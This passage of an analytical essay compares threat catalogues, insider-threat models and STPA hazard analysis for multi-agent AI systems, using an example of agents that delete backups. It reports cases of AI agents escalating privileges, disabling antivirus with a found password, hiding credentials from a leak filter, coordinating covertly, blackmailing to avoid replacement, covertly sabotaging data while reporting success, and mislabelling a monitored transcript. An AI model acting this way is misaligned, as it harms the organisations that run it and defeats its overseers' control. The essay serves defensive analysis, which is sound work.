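In *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (August 2025), Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt proposed 17 additional classes of threat drawn from research on multi-agent security. They judged that OWASP's guide did not cover ten of them and only partly covered the other seven. They did not sort the classes by whether each requires an adversary, but their descriptions and examples make this possible.

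| OWASP coverage, according to Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt | Can arise without an adversary | Needs an adversary, as described |
|---|---|---|
| Not covered | Reasoning collapse; metric overfitting; unsafe delegation escalation; evaluation framework failures; delegation pressure exploits; affective prompt framing; emergent covert coordination; context distortion from security monitoring; multi-agent context confusion | Heterogeneous multi-agent exploits |
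| Partly covered | Goal drift in delegated chains; hallucinated inference; emergent collusion; trust misuse between legitimate agents; emergent insider threats | Multi-agent backdoors; AI supply chain social engineering |

Fourteen of the 17 classes can happen without an adversary, so most of the extension covers the kind of harm that the earlier lists neglected. The names still use the vocabulary of attack ("exploits", "insider threats"), and some classes could be categorised as either adversarial or unintended. In affective prompt framing, for example, one agent sways another by its tone. An executor might sound so confident that the verifier lets a faulty result through, but an outsider could also do this on purpose.

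One classification is already in doubt. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt use "AI supply chain social engineering" to mean manipulating or blackmailing people who maintain open-source software, and they model it on the attack on xz utils, a widely used compression tool. Eleven months later, an agent in AISI's tests put this kind of pressure on a maintainer, although no adversary had told it to.

Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt's verdicts on OWASP's coverage also look a little harsh next to its current taxonomy. They say OWASP treats hallucinations as isolated events, but it describes how hallucinations spread from agent to agent. They say it doesn't cover unsafe delegation escalation, in which an agent inherits powers that nobody meant it to have, but OWASP warns in its December text of implicit privilege escalation when agents inherit excessive permissions. Their criticism holds up better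 for the classes that depend on how agents reason, pass on tasks and check one another.

*Goal drift in delegated chains* occurs when each agent rewords a task for the next and the meaning shifts, even though each rewording is roughly defensible and nobody has tampered with anything. For example, an operator asks for a 20% saving that leaves the company able to recover its data. The planner turns this into "reduce storage by a fifth", and the executor is then told to delete a fifth of the files.

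*Reasoning collapse* is a breakdown in the logic of a plan as it passes between agents. In Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt's example, a planner hands over subgoals so vague that the executor tries actions that make no sense. In the backup case, the planner might say "remove what we don't need", and the executor might conclude that nobody needs the backups because nobody has read them for a year. The task hasn't changed, as it does in goal drift, but the inference is wrong because backups are kept for emergencies and may be needed even if they have never been read.

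*Metric overfitting* happens when agents satisfy the measure of success without achieving what it is meant to measure. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt describe a chain of agents that puts certain keywords in its output because the evaluation script looks for them. They link the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. This class best fits the original story, in which the storage bill was the measure of good storage management.

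In *emergent collusion*, agents approve one another's work because all of them gain by it. A verifier might accept everything the executor produces to keep the task completion rate high. The verifier in the backup example had no such motive. It ran its test as intended, but the test was inadequate, and a better one would have fixed the problem. A colluding verifier would probably get around a better test too, so the operator would have to change the agents' rewards.

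*Context distortion* differs from the other classes because a security control causes it. Suppose the company installs a filter that cleans or rewrites messages between agents. The planner writes "delete files older than two years, except the backups", and the filter removes the exception. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt note that rewriting messages is a way to suppress covert coordination, another class on their list. A team that applied a remedy to each entry on the list could therefore cause one threat while preventing another.

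### Cascading failures and rogue agents

OWASP's best-known format is the top-ten list. OWASP (2025) developed the Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026 with more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners, and published it on 9 December 2025. OWASP's library lists no later edition, but it does include two newer related publications: a 2026 list for applications built on language models and a second version of the guide to securing agentic applications.

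Most of the ten entries describe attacks. ASI02, on the misuse of tools, comes with an example very close to the deleted backups. Sotiropoulos (2026), who co-leads the Top 10, recounts it in *Agentic Security*. A tool accepts commands such as "clean old items", and an attacker's crafted input causes an agent to mistake valid records for old ones and delete them. The agent then sends the data to an outsider. The deletion would be equally believable if no attacker were involved.

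Two entries go further. One is ASI08, cascading failures, which covers "a single fault or malicious event" that spreads through connected agents and does more harm as it spreads. An accidental fault is enough to meet this definition. In Sotiropoulos's example, an agent that monitors a network mistakes ordinary traffic for a coordinated attack. Other defensive agents act on the alert and shut down services, causing an outage at the company. He says the alert could be either hallucinated or planted, so the outage can happen without an attacker. The general explanation above the example mentions only attackers who plant misleading content, but this is probably a copying error, because it repeats the text for ASI06, on poisoned memory, almost word for word.

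The backup example only just counts as a cascade, because the verifier failed to stop the harm but didn't add to it. It would be a clear case if a fourth agent took the approval as proof that the company no longer needed backups, and so cancelled the backup service.

It is less clear whether ASI10, rogue agents, covers the executor. Sotiropoulos's short definition is "compromised or malicious agents" that depart from their intended goals, which excludes an executor that is neither. His fuller explanation includes agents that become "misaligned or compromised" and lists drift in behaviour among the causes, so the executor might qualify after all. *Rogue agents*, a training page from the security company Snyk, covers only malicious or compromised agents, but its point that each action can look reasonable on its own while the pattern causes harm applies to any agent. When that happens, rules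 that check actions one at a time will let all of them through.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario) presents its ten entries as a response to real incidents and names an incident for six of them. Five of the six are attacks or demonstrations of attacks. The sixth involves Replit's agent and is listed under ASI10. The paper gives no incident for cascading failures.

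### Catalogue entries for the deleted backups

A useful entry needs more than a name. It should state the precondition that makes the harm possible, the mechanism that produces it, a sign that it is happening, and a control. The company could write these four, using classes from Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt:

| Entry | Precondition | Mechanism | Sign | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target met by destruction (metric overfitting) | The task sets a figure to reach, the executor can delete files, and the verifier checks only the figure | Deletion is the easiest way to reach the figure, and the loss does not affect the score | Stored volume drops sharply, mostly in files that nobody has opened for months | The executor can only move files to a holding area; a person approves permanent deletion after a successful trial restore |
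| Lost condition (goal drift) | An agent rewords the task, and the executor never sees the original | "Save 20% and keep us able to recover" becomes "free up 20%" | The executor's instruction lacks a condition that the operator's contained | Every agent passes on the operator's exact words along with the subtask |
| Automatic approval (emergent collusion) | The verifier and the executor share a score for completed tasks | Approval raises the verifier's score whether or not the work is good | The verifier rejects almost nothing, including bad results that testers plant | The operator scores the verifier separately, on the errors it catches |
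| Exception lost in a filter (context distortion) | A security filter rewrites messages between agents | The filter drops "except the backups" | Exceptions and negatives differ between the text before and after the filter | The filter blocks suspicious messages instead of rewriting them; access settings, not messages, protect the backups |

Only the first entry describes the original story. The others start differently but lead to the same loss, and the company would want to know which had occurred because the controls aren't interchangeable. A trial restore catches missing backups whatever the cause, but changing how the verifier is scored won't fix a filter that drops exceptions.

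None of the four entries has a field for the attacker's name, and none needs one, because an outsider who wanted the backups deleted could use the first precondition as easily as the executor did. Where the cause matters, a catalogue can record it separately, as NIST did with its four types of threat source. Trend Micro's *Rogue AI Part 4* similarly recommends recording who or what caused a risk, whether it was accidental or intentional, and at what stage it arose.

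### The objection that lists are always incomplete

Those entries were easy to write because the story came first. A list holds only what someone has already imagined, so it suits emergent behaviour poorly. A long list can also make a team overconfident, because the team may feel that it has finished once it has answered all 17 of OWASP's threats. Trend Micro observes that accidental risks often stem from a weakness that matches neither an attack technique in ATLAS nor a vulnerability on an OWASP list.

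The incidents of 2026 are a rough test of Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt's list, which was written nearly a year earlier. Its class of emergent covert coordination covers agents that develop their own ways of signalling to get round safety measures, such as a planner and a verifier that agree on a hidden flag to fool a content filter. A team that had taken this class seriously might have checked everything OpenAI's agents shared for places where one could leave a note for another, and so found the package server that became their message board. The list therefore did rather well at anticipating how the agents would communicate. But nobody could have predicted from it that they would attack Hugging Face, or that they would do so because of a check that OpenAI never built.

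This is encouraging, but matching a list to events afterwards is easy, and 17 broad classes will fit many events. A more revealing test is whether people who use a list put the same incident in the same class. OWASP has classified the Replit deletion inconsistently across its own lists. Sotiropoulos and colleagues put it under rogue agents. The taxonomy that OWASP updated that same month to match the Top 10 puts it under supply chain attacks, next to a case in which someone planted a destructive instruction in Amazon's coding agent.

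The difference matters in practice because the main appeal of a catalogue is that it links threats to controls. OWASP filed the Replit incident under supply chain attacks, for which the controls include digitally signed components and peer review of new versions. Neither would have kept Replit's agent away from Jason Lemkin's database. In its own summary of the incident, OWASP lists poor separation between the test and live environments among the causes, and Replit promised to fix this, but the supply chain heading directs readers to other controls.

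Defenders of catalogues can reply that this is an argument for organising them by mechanism. The possible harms are endless, but they may come about in far fewer ways, such as when a test leaves out something that matters, a condition gets lost between agents, or an agent has more access than its task needs. An entry for incomplete tests would cover both the deleted backups and an agent that speeds up a program by removing its safety checks, even if nobody had thought of that second case. But such an entry is vague because every test leaves out something that matters, and the team still has to work out what its own test omits.

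Catalogues can also grow after each incident, as ATT&CK does for attacks. Sotiropoulos lists an "evidence-driven refresh" from real incidents among the aims of the agentic Top 10. This works only if companies choose to disclose what went wrong, in enough detail to show the mechanism. Somebody also has to suffer each new kind of harm before it can be added this way.

Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt offer a partial answer to that: look for surprises on purpose. They suggest letting agents interact in a sandbox for, say, 100 steps while analysts log everything and watch for new kinds of activity. They also mention chaos engineering, in which testers delay or corrupt messages to see how the system copes, and trials in which one agent proposes something unsafe to see whether another objects. Any of these methods could reveal a threat to add to the catalogue before it causes an accident. A small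 trial would probably still miss rare behaviour. Only a small minority of OpenAI's agents used the message board, so a company that tests three agents for 100 steps might well see nothing unusual.

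## The second view: treat the agent as an insider threat

On the second view, companies should limit the risk from agents the way they limit the risk from employees. Companies give employees keys and passwords without having a complete list of what they might do wrong. They limit the risk by vetting employees first, restricting what each one can access, and watching for signs of trouble. Like an employee, an agent has valid credentials, knows the systems it works on, and can act against the interests of the organisation that runs it.

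In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) make this case to the US government. They reduce insider risk to two elements, authorised access and actions that can do damage "either intentionally or unintentionally". Official US definitions already cover harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", as does the older research on unintentional insiders. A security team can therefore use the method without deciding whether an agent has intentions. Pistillo and colleagues complain that most insider rules refer to "a person", so an agent on a classified network can fall outside a programme that would cover a clerk with the same access.

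*Signals in the Noise* (2026), on how analysts might detect AI systems that have escaped control, leaves intentions aside for a related reason. It favours modelling what analysts can observe, since they "cannot interview a rogue AI or debrief its associates."

Some in industry share this view. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026), Google DeepMind now treats its own agents as potential insider threats in its planning. Two practitioners quoted in Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) sum up the same advice as limiting agents' permissions and logging everything the agents do.

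### Building an insider model

Models of human insiders try to estimate who might do harm and when. One that *Insight into Insiders and IT* (2018) describes combines stresses in the person's surroundings, personal characteristics, capability and counterproductive behaviour. A working version for a security team needs four parts: what the insider can reach (access), what would let a harmful act go through (opportunity), what pushes towards it (pressure), and what an observer might notice beforehand (warning signs). For the deleted backups, the company could compare the executor with a human storage administrator:

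| Part | Human administrator | Executor | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Can delete any file, including backups | The same | Keep one set of backups outside the account |
| Opportunity | Nobody reviews deletions | The verifier checks only the bill | Require a second approval for bulk deletions |
| Pressure | Debts, a grievance, fear of missing a target | An order to save 20%, with no accepted way to report that it can't be done safely | Accept "8% is the most I can save without touching the backups" as a finished task |
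| Warning signs | Asks for access outside the job | Lists the backup folders during a cost-cutting task, or writes a plan that includes them | Pause the run before it deletes anything |

The row on pressure is the most useful addition to a threat catalogue. An operator writes most of the pressures on an agent itself and can reread them, whereas an employer rarely knows about an administrator's debts. *Towards Modeling Cybersecurity Behavior of Humans in Organizations* (2026) makes a similar translation, in which an employee's role becomes the agent's system prompt (its standing instructions) and the organisation's culture might become the model's alignment training.

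*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) goes further and proposes one taxonomy for human and AI insiders. Paul Martin used to run the British government's agency for protective security, and Sarah Mercer works at the Alan Turing Institute. They compare insiders by whether the harm is deliberate, whether an outsider directs it, how well the insider hides it, whether the tendency predates the job, and how much access the insider has. The executor is an unusual insider by these measures. It had plenty of access, but no outsider directed it and it hid nothing, so security staff looking for concealment would have found none.

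Martin and Mercer also divide protective measures into those an organisation applies before it trusts someone and those it applies afterwards. Before deployment, a model's published documentation can serve as a sort of CV, and tests of honesty and competence can stand in for references. They also imagine AISI keeping something like criminal records for AI systems. After deployment, the organisation can monitor the model, and they suggest having models from different vendors check one another's work, as the equivalent of colleagues who report odd behaviour.

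Some of this would be easier with agents than with people, because a company can put a model through thousands of trials, which it couldn't do with a job applicant. But Martin and Mercer concede that many established practices in personnel security have only limited evidence behind them.

### Irregular's office agents

*Emergent Cyber Behavior*, published in March 2026 by the AI security company Irregular, describes the experiments that most closely resemble an office insider threat. Irregular built a working network for a fictional firm called MegaCorp and gave agents three routine jobs. Irregular does not say how many runs it made, how often the agents misbehaved or which models it used, though the Irish Examiner's *'Exploit every vulnerability'* reports that the agents used publicly available models from Google, X, OpenAI and Anthropic.

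- *Research.* A lead agent asked an analyst agent to find a fact in the company's internal wiki, in a document that only administrators could open. The analyst reported this and apologised. The lead agent, whose instructions said "Do not take no for an answer!", claimed that the board was furious and demanded another attempt. The analyst then found a weakness in the wiki's software, gave itself administrator access and fetched the document.
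- *Backups.* A user asked an agent on a backup server to download a file that was in fact malware, and the antivirus program blocked it. In at least one run the agent found an administrator's password in a nearby file and used it to switch off the protection.
- *Social media.* A user told a pair of agents to include login details in a public post and falsely claimed that management had approved. The reviewing agent usually refused. In some runs the writing agent talked it round, and together they disguised the password so that a filter against leaks would miss it.

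The web summary of Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* introduces these results with "No one asked them to" and says that no adversarial prompting was involved. That description fits only the research task. In the other two, a malicious user wanted the harmful result, although the agents came up with the means. Even in the research task, the operator demanded persistence in the prompt and told the lead agent to have obstacles worked around creatively. Irregular replies that designers often write prompts like this because they make agents more successful. That is fair, and it makes the result more worrying for anyone who has copied such a prompt.

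The frequency is harder to judge. The summary refers to "a meaningful fraction of runs", but the full report says that the backup agent was likely to stop at the antivirus warning and that the social media agents refused in most cases. So the experiments show that ordinary office agents can do this, but give very little evidence of how often they would.

Irregular also says that by conventional standards MegaCorp "did everything right", including least privilege, which means giving each user or program only the access its task needs. Yet someone had left an administrator's password in the backup agent's tool folder. Irregular itself calls this a common bad practice, and it would have helped a human insider too.

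Irregular has a commercial interest in the subject. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* (2026) reports that it raised $80 million in 2025 at a valuation of $450 million. It is also a party to the argument over what caused the 2026 incidents, because it built the tests in which Anthropic's models attacked real companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Meta blames it for a similar case. In The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, says the models compounded his company's error by acting in powerful and unexpected ways. He may well be right, and Anthropic's later analysis partly supports him. But a company in this position benefits when people see the agent as the threat, and the March report would be easier to trust if it included its numbers.

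### Anthropic's agentic misalignment study

Much of the discussion of AI agents as insider threats goes back to a study that Anthropic released on 20 June 2025 (date from Radical Compliance's *Oh Boy*, 2025). According to TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025), researchers put 16 models from several developers in simulated companies, giving each one control of an email account and a harmless business goal. They then put the model under pressure, either by changing the company's plans to conflict with its goal or by letting it learn that it faced replacement.

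*Agentic misalignment* (2025), an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that every model did something harmful in at least some conditions, such as blackmail or leaking company secrets. Without the threat and the conflict, the models behaved well. An instruction not to blackmail anyone reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. The highest blackmail rate Anthropic reports is 96%, for Claude Opus 4.

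Critics said the scenarios were contrived because the researchers had closed off the ethical ways to reach the goal and had left material for blackmail where the model would read it. DLA Piper describes two versions of the objection. A model trained on science fiction may be playing the rogue AI that the story seems to call for, or it may use the compromising detail because a detail in a story is usually there for a reason. The email would harm its recipient under either explanation. But the objection is a strong reason not to read 96% as a forecast, since few real offices combine a shutdown notice, a secret affair and no ethical alternative.

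The old rates don't describe current Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the test, with no blackmail. Anthropic now thinks the behaviour came mostly from initial training on text, and that later safety training, which was almost all ordinary chat without tools, failed to remove it. In one experiment, training on examples of good conduct in similar scenarios cut misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the model's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to 3%.

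A perfect score can mislead because the model may know it is being tested. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's safety report on Haiku 4.5, in which the company withheld the full results for these scenarios. The model so often wrote that it was probably being evaluated that Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its real behaviour.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) then looked for new failures. In one scenario, an AI laboratory tells an agent to run an experiment the agent has already objected to. Each of 12 models went through this scenario 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its runs, 11 times covertly. In one of the covert cases, it replaced the key data with zeros and reported a successful run. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once. The other ten models never did in 200 runs, though all of them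 sometimes overrode the team and admitted it.

The researchers had adjusted the scenario to provoke failures, especially from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so the results can't be used to rank the models. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini also wrote that it might be in an evaluation.

Another of their experiments matters for any company that uses one model to check another. Claude models had to label transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an order on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt said the label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer in 85.6% of calls. When the prompt reversed the consequence, the rate fell to 16.7%. With the original consequence but a stricter definition of the label, it was 6.7%, mostly because the model declined to answer. A verifier checking a storage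 bill has no comparable moral reason to lie, but the operator should not assume that the consequences of a checker's report have no effect on what it reports.

### Where the comparison with employees fails

Deterrence is the first part of the insider-threat approach to fail when the insider is an agent. An employee may leave the archive alone for fear of losing the job, but Earnest (2026) writes in *When AI agents go rogue* that "agents don't feel deterrence". This is a concession, because Earnest works for a company that sells insider-style monitoring. Martin and Mercer keep a role for deterrence by aiming it at outsiders who might manipulate an agent, but this does not deter the agent that carries out the action.

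Dismissal works poorly as well. A dismissed employee takes their habits along, but if the company stops the executor, its next run starts from the same model with the same tendencies. The company has to change the model, the instructions or the permissions for every run. Threatening an agent with replacement could backfire, since that was one of the two triggers in the 2025 study. But a developer can retrain a model in a way that no employer can retrain a person. In one Anthropic experiment, training on documents about the model's principles and on stories of well-behaved AI cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. An operator that rents the model usually has to wait for the developer to do this.

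Motive causes more confusion, because people mean different things by an insider. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls the human analogy "precise", but its insider is an agent with subtly wrong goals that behaves well in every test and goes astray only in use. It concludes that no test before deployment can detect such an agent, but this follows only from defining the agent as one that passes every test. The executor is a much simpler case, because it needed no motive beyond the task and a trial run with dummy backups would quite possibly have exposed it. A company that prepares only for agents with hidden goals may skip a simple test that could have saved its files.

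*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares British guidance on insider risk with a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) written for a research exercise. It notes that some of the feared risks may never materialise if an agent has no motivation. But the comparison also showed that the safety case had missed harm caused by people and agents together, since an AI could influence employees or open the way for an outsider. Irregular's backup and social media tasks are examples of this, and the insider view handles them better than a strict division between attacks and accidents would.

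Unlike human administrators, who differ in temperament, copies of a model share weak points, though they don't always act alike. Several runs of Claude Opus 4.7, for example, attacked the same wrong company. A rule that two people must approve a deletion relies on their errors being largely independent. If the executor and the verifier run on the same model, a bad argument that persuades one is more likely to persuade the other. Using models from different vendors should help, although the summer 2026 tests found some unauthorised interference in models from all six developers.

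An insider programme also tends to assess one suspect at a time. In Irregular's research task, the lead agent never touched the wiki, and the analyst had reported failure until the lead agent pushed it. Assessing either agent alone would miss much of the cause. Harm can also arise without pressure between agents. Suppose the company keeps backups at two sites, with an executor at each. Each executor sees that the other site holds a copy, and both delete their own in the same hour. Each log shows a permitted deletion with a sensible reason, so a reviewer who read the logs separately would clear both agents.

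## The third view: analyse hazards and controls instead of threats

When the executors at two sites each delete a backup because the other site has one, nobody can identify one of them as the one at fault. Safety engineers know this kind of accident well, and *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The ferries and the devices both worked, but the ferries moved the cars with their engines off, so the devices disabled them all and the ferry system was at a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

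Another of their examples is closer to the case of the deleted backups. A Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile, as the test plan required. Apparently nobody knew that the software would substitute a different missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna was in the dummy missile's way, so the software fired a live missile from a better position.

On the third view, a team should start from the losses it cannot accept and work back to the commands that could cause them, whether or not anyone is attacking. This approach is attractive for AI agents because losses are much easier to foresee than the ways an agent might cause them. A company that stores data can quickly say what it is afraid of losing, even though nobody can list every way an agent might lose it.

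### STAMP and the four steps of STPA

This view is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. Older methods of hazard analysis divide a system into parts, identify how each part could fail, and often combine the probabilities of those failures. STAMP treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which can be a person, a program or an organisation, gives commands to a process and gets feedback about it, in order to keep the process within limits called safety constraints. An accident happens when the controls fail to enforce these constraints, which is possible even if every part works.

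A controller acts on its model of the process, and that model may be wrong. Leveson and Thomas cite the Mars Polar Lander, whose landing legs produced false signals when they unfolded. The software registered a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. Engineers expected the false signals, but the software requirements didn't mention them.

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the method for finding such problems in advance. It has four steps:

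1. *Define losses and hazards.* A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as a death, a leak or a failed mission. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst outside conditions, whatever brought that state about. Leveson and Thomas recommend at most seven to ten hazards. The team then reverses each hazard to get a constraint: "aircraft fly too close together" becomes "aircraft must keep a minimum distance".
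2. *Draw the control structure.* The diagram shows who can give commands to whom, and what feedback comes back. Commands point down and feedback points up.
3. *Find the unsafe control actions.* An unsafe control action is a command, or a missing command, that leads to a hazard in a particular context. "Apply the brakes" is right when an aircraft lands and dangerous when it takes off.
4. *Trace the scenarios.* The team works out why a controller might give an unsafe command, and why a safe command might not be carried out.

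In the third step, the analyst goes through each command and considers four ways it could be unsafe:

- *Not given:* the controller fails to give a command that the situation requires.
- *Wrongly given:* the controller gives a command that causes a hazard.
- *Wrong time or order:* the command would be safe, but comes too early, too late or out of sequence.
- *Wrong duration:* the action stops too soon or goes on too long.

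Leveson and Thomas call these four types "provably complete", but the analysis can still be incomplete because the analyst has to think of the contexts in which each command would do harm.

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists flawed assumptions and missing requirements among the causes that STPA can help anticipate. In the backup example, the company wrongly assumed that a lower bill meant the agents had done the job well, and it never required them to keep its data recoverable.

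### The deleted backups in four steps

For the three agents, the company might name two losses: permanently losing data it needs, and continuing to pay for storage it doesn't need. Including the second stops the team from solving the first by banning all deletion. The matching hazards are that some live data has no restorable copy and the company is storing useless files.

A hazard can exist before any loss occurs. When the executor deletes the backups, the company enters the first hazard immediately, but it loses nothing until the live data also fails. That could take months, and until then the company could make new backups.

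The control structure has the same arrows as the STRIDE diagram, but sorts them into commands, which run down from the company to the storage, and feedback, which runs back up. This shows a gap. The only feedback from the storage is a sum of money, so nobody gets any feedback on whether a restore would work.

The table follows five possible problems through the four steps.

| Hazard (step 1) | Controller and command (step 2) | Unsafe control action (step 3) | Scenario (step 4) | Constraint to enforce |
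|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restorable copy | Verifier: reject the work | *Not given:* the verifier accepts a saving that removed the only backups | The verifier sees only the bill, which falls whether the executor deletes rubbish or backups | No deletion becomes permanent until the verifier has completed a test restore |
| No restorable copy | Executor: delete files | *Wrongly given:* the executor deletes backups when no other restorable copy exists | The executor's instructions mention the 20% and nothing about recovery | The storage system refuses to delete the last restorable copy |
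| No restorable copy | Executor: delete files | *Wrong order:* the executor deletes an old backup before anyone has tested the new one | The copying tool reports success once it has sent the files, even if they arrive damaged | The storage system keeps the old backup until a restore from the new one succeeds |
| No restorable copy | Executor: run a clean-up | *Wrong duration:* the clean-up continues past the 20% target and reaches the backups | The bill comes monthly, so the executor gets no sign that it has saved enough | The executor deletes in small batches and checks the stored volume after each |
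| Useless files | Executor: delete files | *Not given:* the executor leaves thousands of duplicates in place | A person has to approve every deletion, and nobody has time | The company specifies in advance which kinds of file the executor may delete alone |

To fill in the first row, somebody has to ask when a missing rejection would do harm, which raises the question that STRIDE missed about what the verifier's test leaves out. The same row also shows a timing problem, because the verifier originally checked the bill after the deletion, when even a perfect check could only have reported the damage. An attack through a hidden instruction in a stored file would not need a new row. It would be another scenario for the second row, and the storage system would refuse the resulting deletion too.

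All five constraints are meant to keep the company out of a hazard. Leveson and Thomas also recommend constraints for when prevention fails, and the company in the story had none. One such constraint would be that if live data loses its last restorable copy, somebody must find out and make a new one within, say, a day.

A constraint also needs something other than the agent's good behaviour to enforce it. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes deriving constraints with STPA and enforcing them through information flow control, which restricts where data may go. This approach aims to make unsafe flows impossible, whereas a probabilistic check would only make them less likely. For the backups, a rule might prevent the delete tool from accepting any file labelled as a backup, which would work only if the labels were correct.

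Hindsight helped to fill in this table, as it did with the catalogue entries. The starting point took no special foresight, though, since anyone who runs a storage system would worry first about losing data. The second row is harder, because somebody has to imagine the executor deleting the only backups. STPA helps by making the analyst ask when each command would be harmful.

### Two studies of AI and loss of control

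In STAMP, every accident is a loss of control, because the system has left its safe limits. People who work on AI safety use the phrase more narrowly, for cases where humans can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Two recent studies apply Leveson's methods to this narrower problem.

*STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, December 2025) analyses a deliberately simple arrangement in which a human controls a process that contains an AI system in operation. It tabulates ways the AI system could cause the controller, the process, the commands or the feedback to fail, and a team can use the table as prompts in the fourth step of STPA. The causes include the AI system working faster than its human controller, the system having more knowledge, and dependency, where the system is too valuable to switch off. In one scenario,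 the AI system has goals its designers did not intend, and complies with a stop command only when this doesn't interfere with those goals.

Barrett and colleagues demonstrate the table on a fictional intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They acknowledge that they did not compare STPA with other methods and that no hazard analysis can guarantee to find everything. They also excluded interactions between AI agents inside the process. A team that applied their model to the backup example would have to put all three agents in one box, which would hide the difference between what the executor did and what the verifier checked.

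In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (June 2026) studied the more specific case of a coding agent working inside the company that developed it. They reconstructed a generic company from what AI developers have published and assumed that it already had sandboxes, monitoring and human review of code. They then used three methods to examine what could still go wrong.

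STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) is a method for finding gaps in a description of how an organisation plans to control something. Carlucci and colleagues found about 50 points to question in the published safety frameworks and related documents. For example, the documents name someone who can expand the use of a model before a full audit, but nobody with the matching power to reduce it. They also describe lists of permitted commands without saying who decides what goes on them. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that the companies may well have filled these gaps internally.

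STPA found timing problems in particular. In one unsafe control action, the safety team stops the agent only after it has produced something harmful, either because the alert arrived late or because the organisation took too long to decide. For each hazard, Carlucci and colleagues wrote constraints to prevent it, detect and correct it, and repair the damage. For instance, if an agent has used permissions it shouldn't have had, the repair includes cancelling any credentials it obtained and removing any accounts it created.

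FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) looks at how a well-designed system can degrade through ordinary use. It produced four patterns:

- Controls drift in the same direction, because the same pressures, such as productivity and too many alerts, lead people to relax all of them.
- The company switches to a new model overnight, but its monitoring is still tuned to the old one.
- Code and tests written by the agent gradually become the standard against which people judge its later work.
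- A reviewer reads the agent's explanation along with the code and ends up checking whether the code matches the explanation, which is less than an independent review.

The last of these could easily affect the backups. If the executor reports that it "removed unused files", a human reviewer may check that nobody had used the files and approve the deletion.

Carlucci and colleagues list about 30 general scenarios, and some of them also fit the original backup story. This is a better sign than a fit with a table written to match the story. One scenario is feedback that is accurate but measures the wrong thing, such as a bill. Another is a controller that understands its task more broadly than intended.

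The study also came out a month before the attack on Hugging Face, and one of the hazards it lists is an AI system working on a problem beyond what it has been validated for, which fits the unsolved tasks that OpenAI set its agents. But all six losses in the study are to the developer, such as lost revenue, reputation and control over its own code. Carlucci and colleagues chose this boundary to keep the analysis manageable. It means that a break-in at another company would count only through its effect on the developer's reputation or legal position.

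Carlucci and colleagues had no access to operational data, so they could not confirm that any of these problems occurs in practice. FRAM also assumes that nobody is deliberately working around the controls. The two studies aren't fully independent, since Sean Fillingham co-wrote both. Together they show that the method can be applied to AI systems and produces plausible results, but neither shows that using it has prevented an accident.

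### Comparisons with threat lists

STPA-Sec, a version of STPA for security, keeps the same basic framework. *An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (2020) contrasts such methods, which start from the whole system and its interactions, with methods that start from components.

The most direct comparison with STRIDE is *A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS* (Sahay, Sepulveda Estay and colleagues, 2022), which applies all three methods to the same model of a ship. CORAS is a risk method that uses diagrams and brainstorming. For STPA-Sec, the paper examines one command, in which the engine controller starts the pump that fills or empties the ballast tanks. A wrong water level can unbalance the ship. The paper lists 17 ways this command could be unsafe, including wrong settings, a crew error, a congested network and a hacker.

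Sahay and colleagues concluded that STPA-Sec reveals more hazardous situations at the design stage, and that its recommendations hold whatever the source of the problem. However, STPA-Sec did not show how an attacker would take over the engine controller, and its list of causes left out confidentiality. STRIDE was very good for listing attacks on each component but did not cover safety. Sahay and colleagues recommend using the threats found with STRIDE as inputs to the other two methods.

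The backup table has the same weakness. A leak was not on the list of losses, so the table contains nothing about the executor exposing customers' files, a risk that STRIDE identified immediately.

Other comparisons had similar results. According to *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020), Wei and Madnick applied STPA-Sec and a method called CHASSIS to carmakers' over-the-air software updates. STPA-Sec identified more hazards, while CHASSIS was better for tracking information through its life cycle. Torkildson, Li and Johnsen found that STPA-Sec can miss essential security issues, and recommended combining it with threat models based on data flows.

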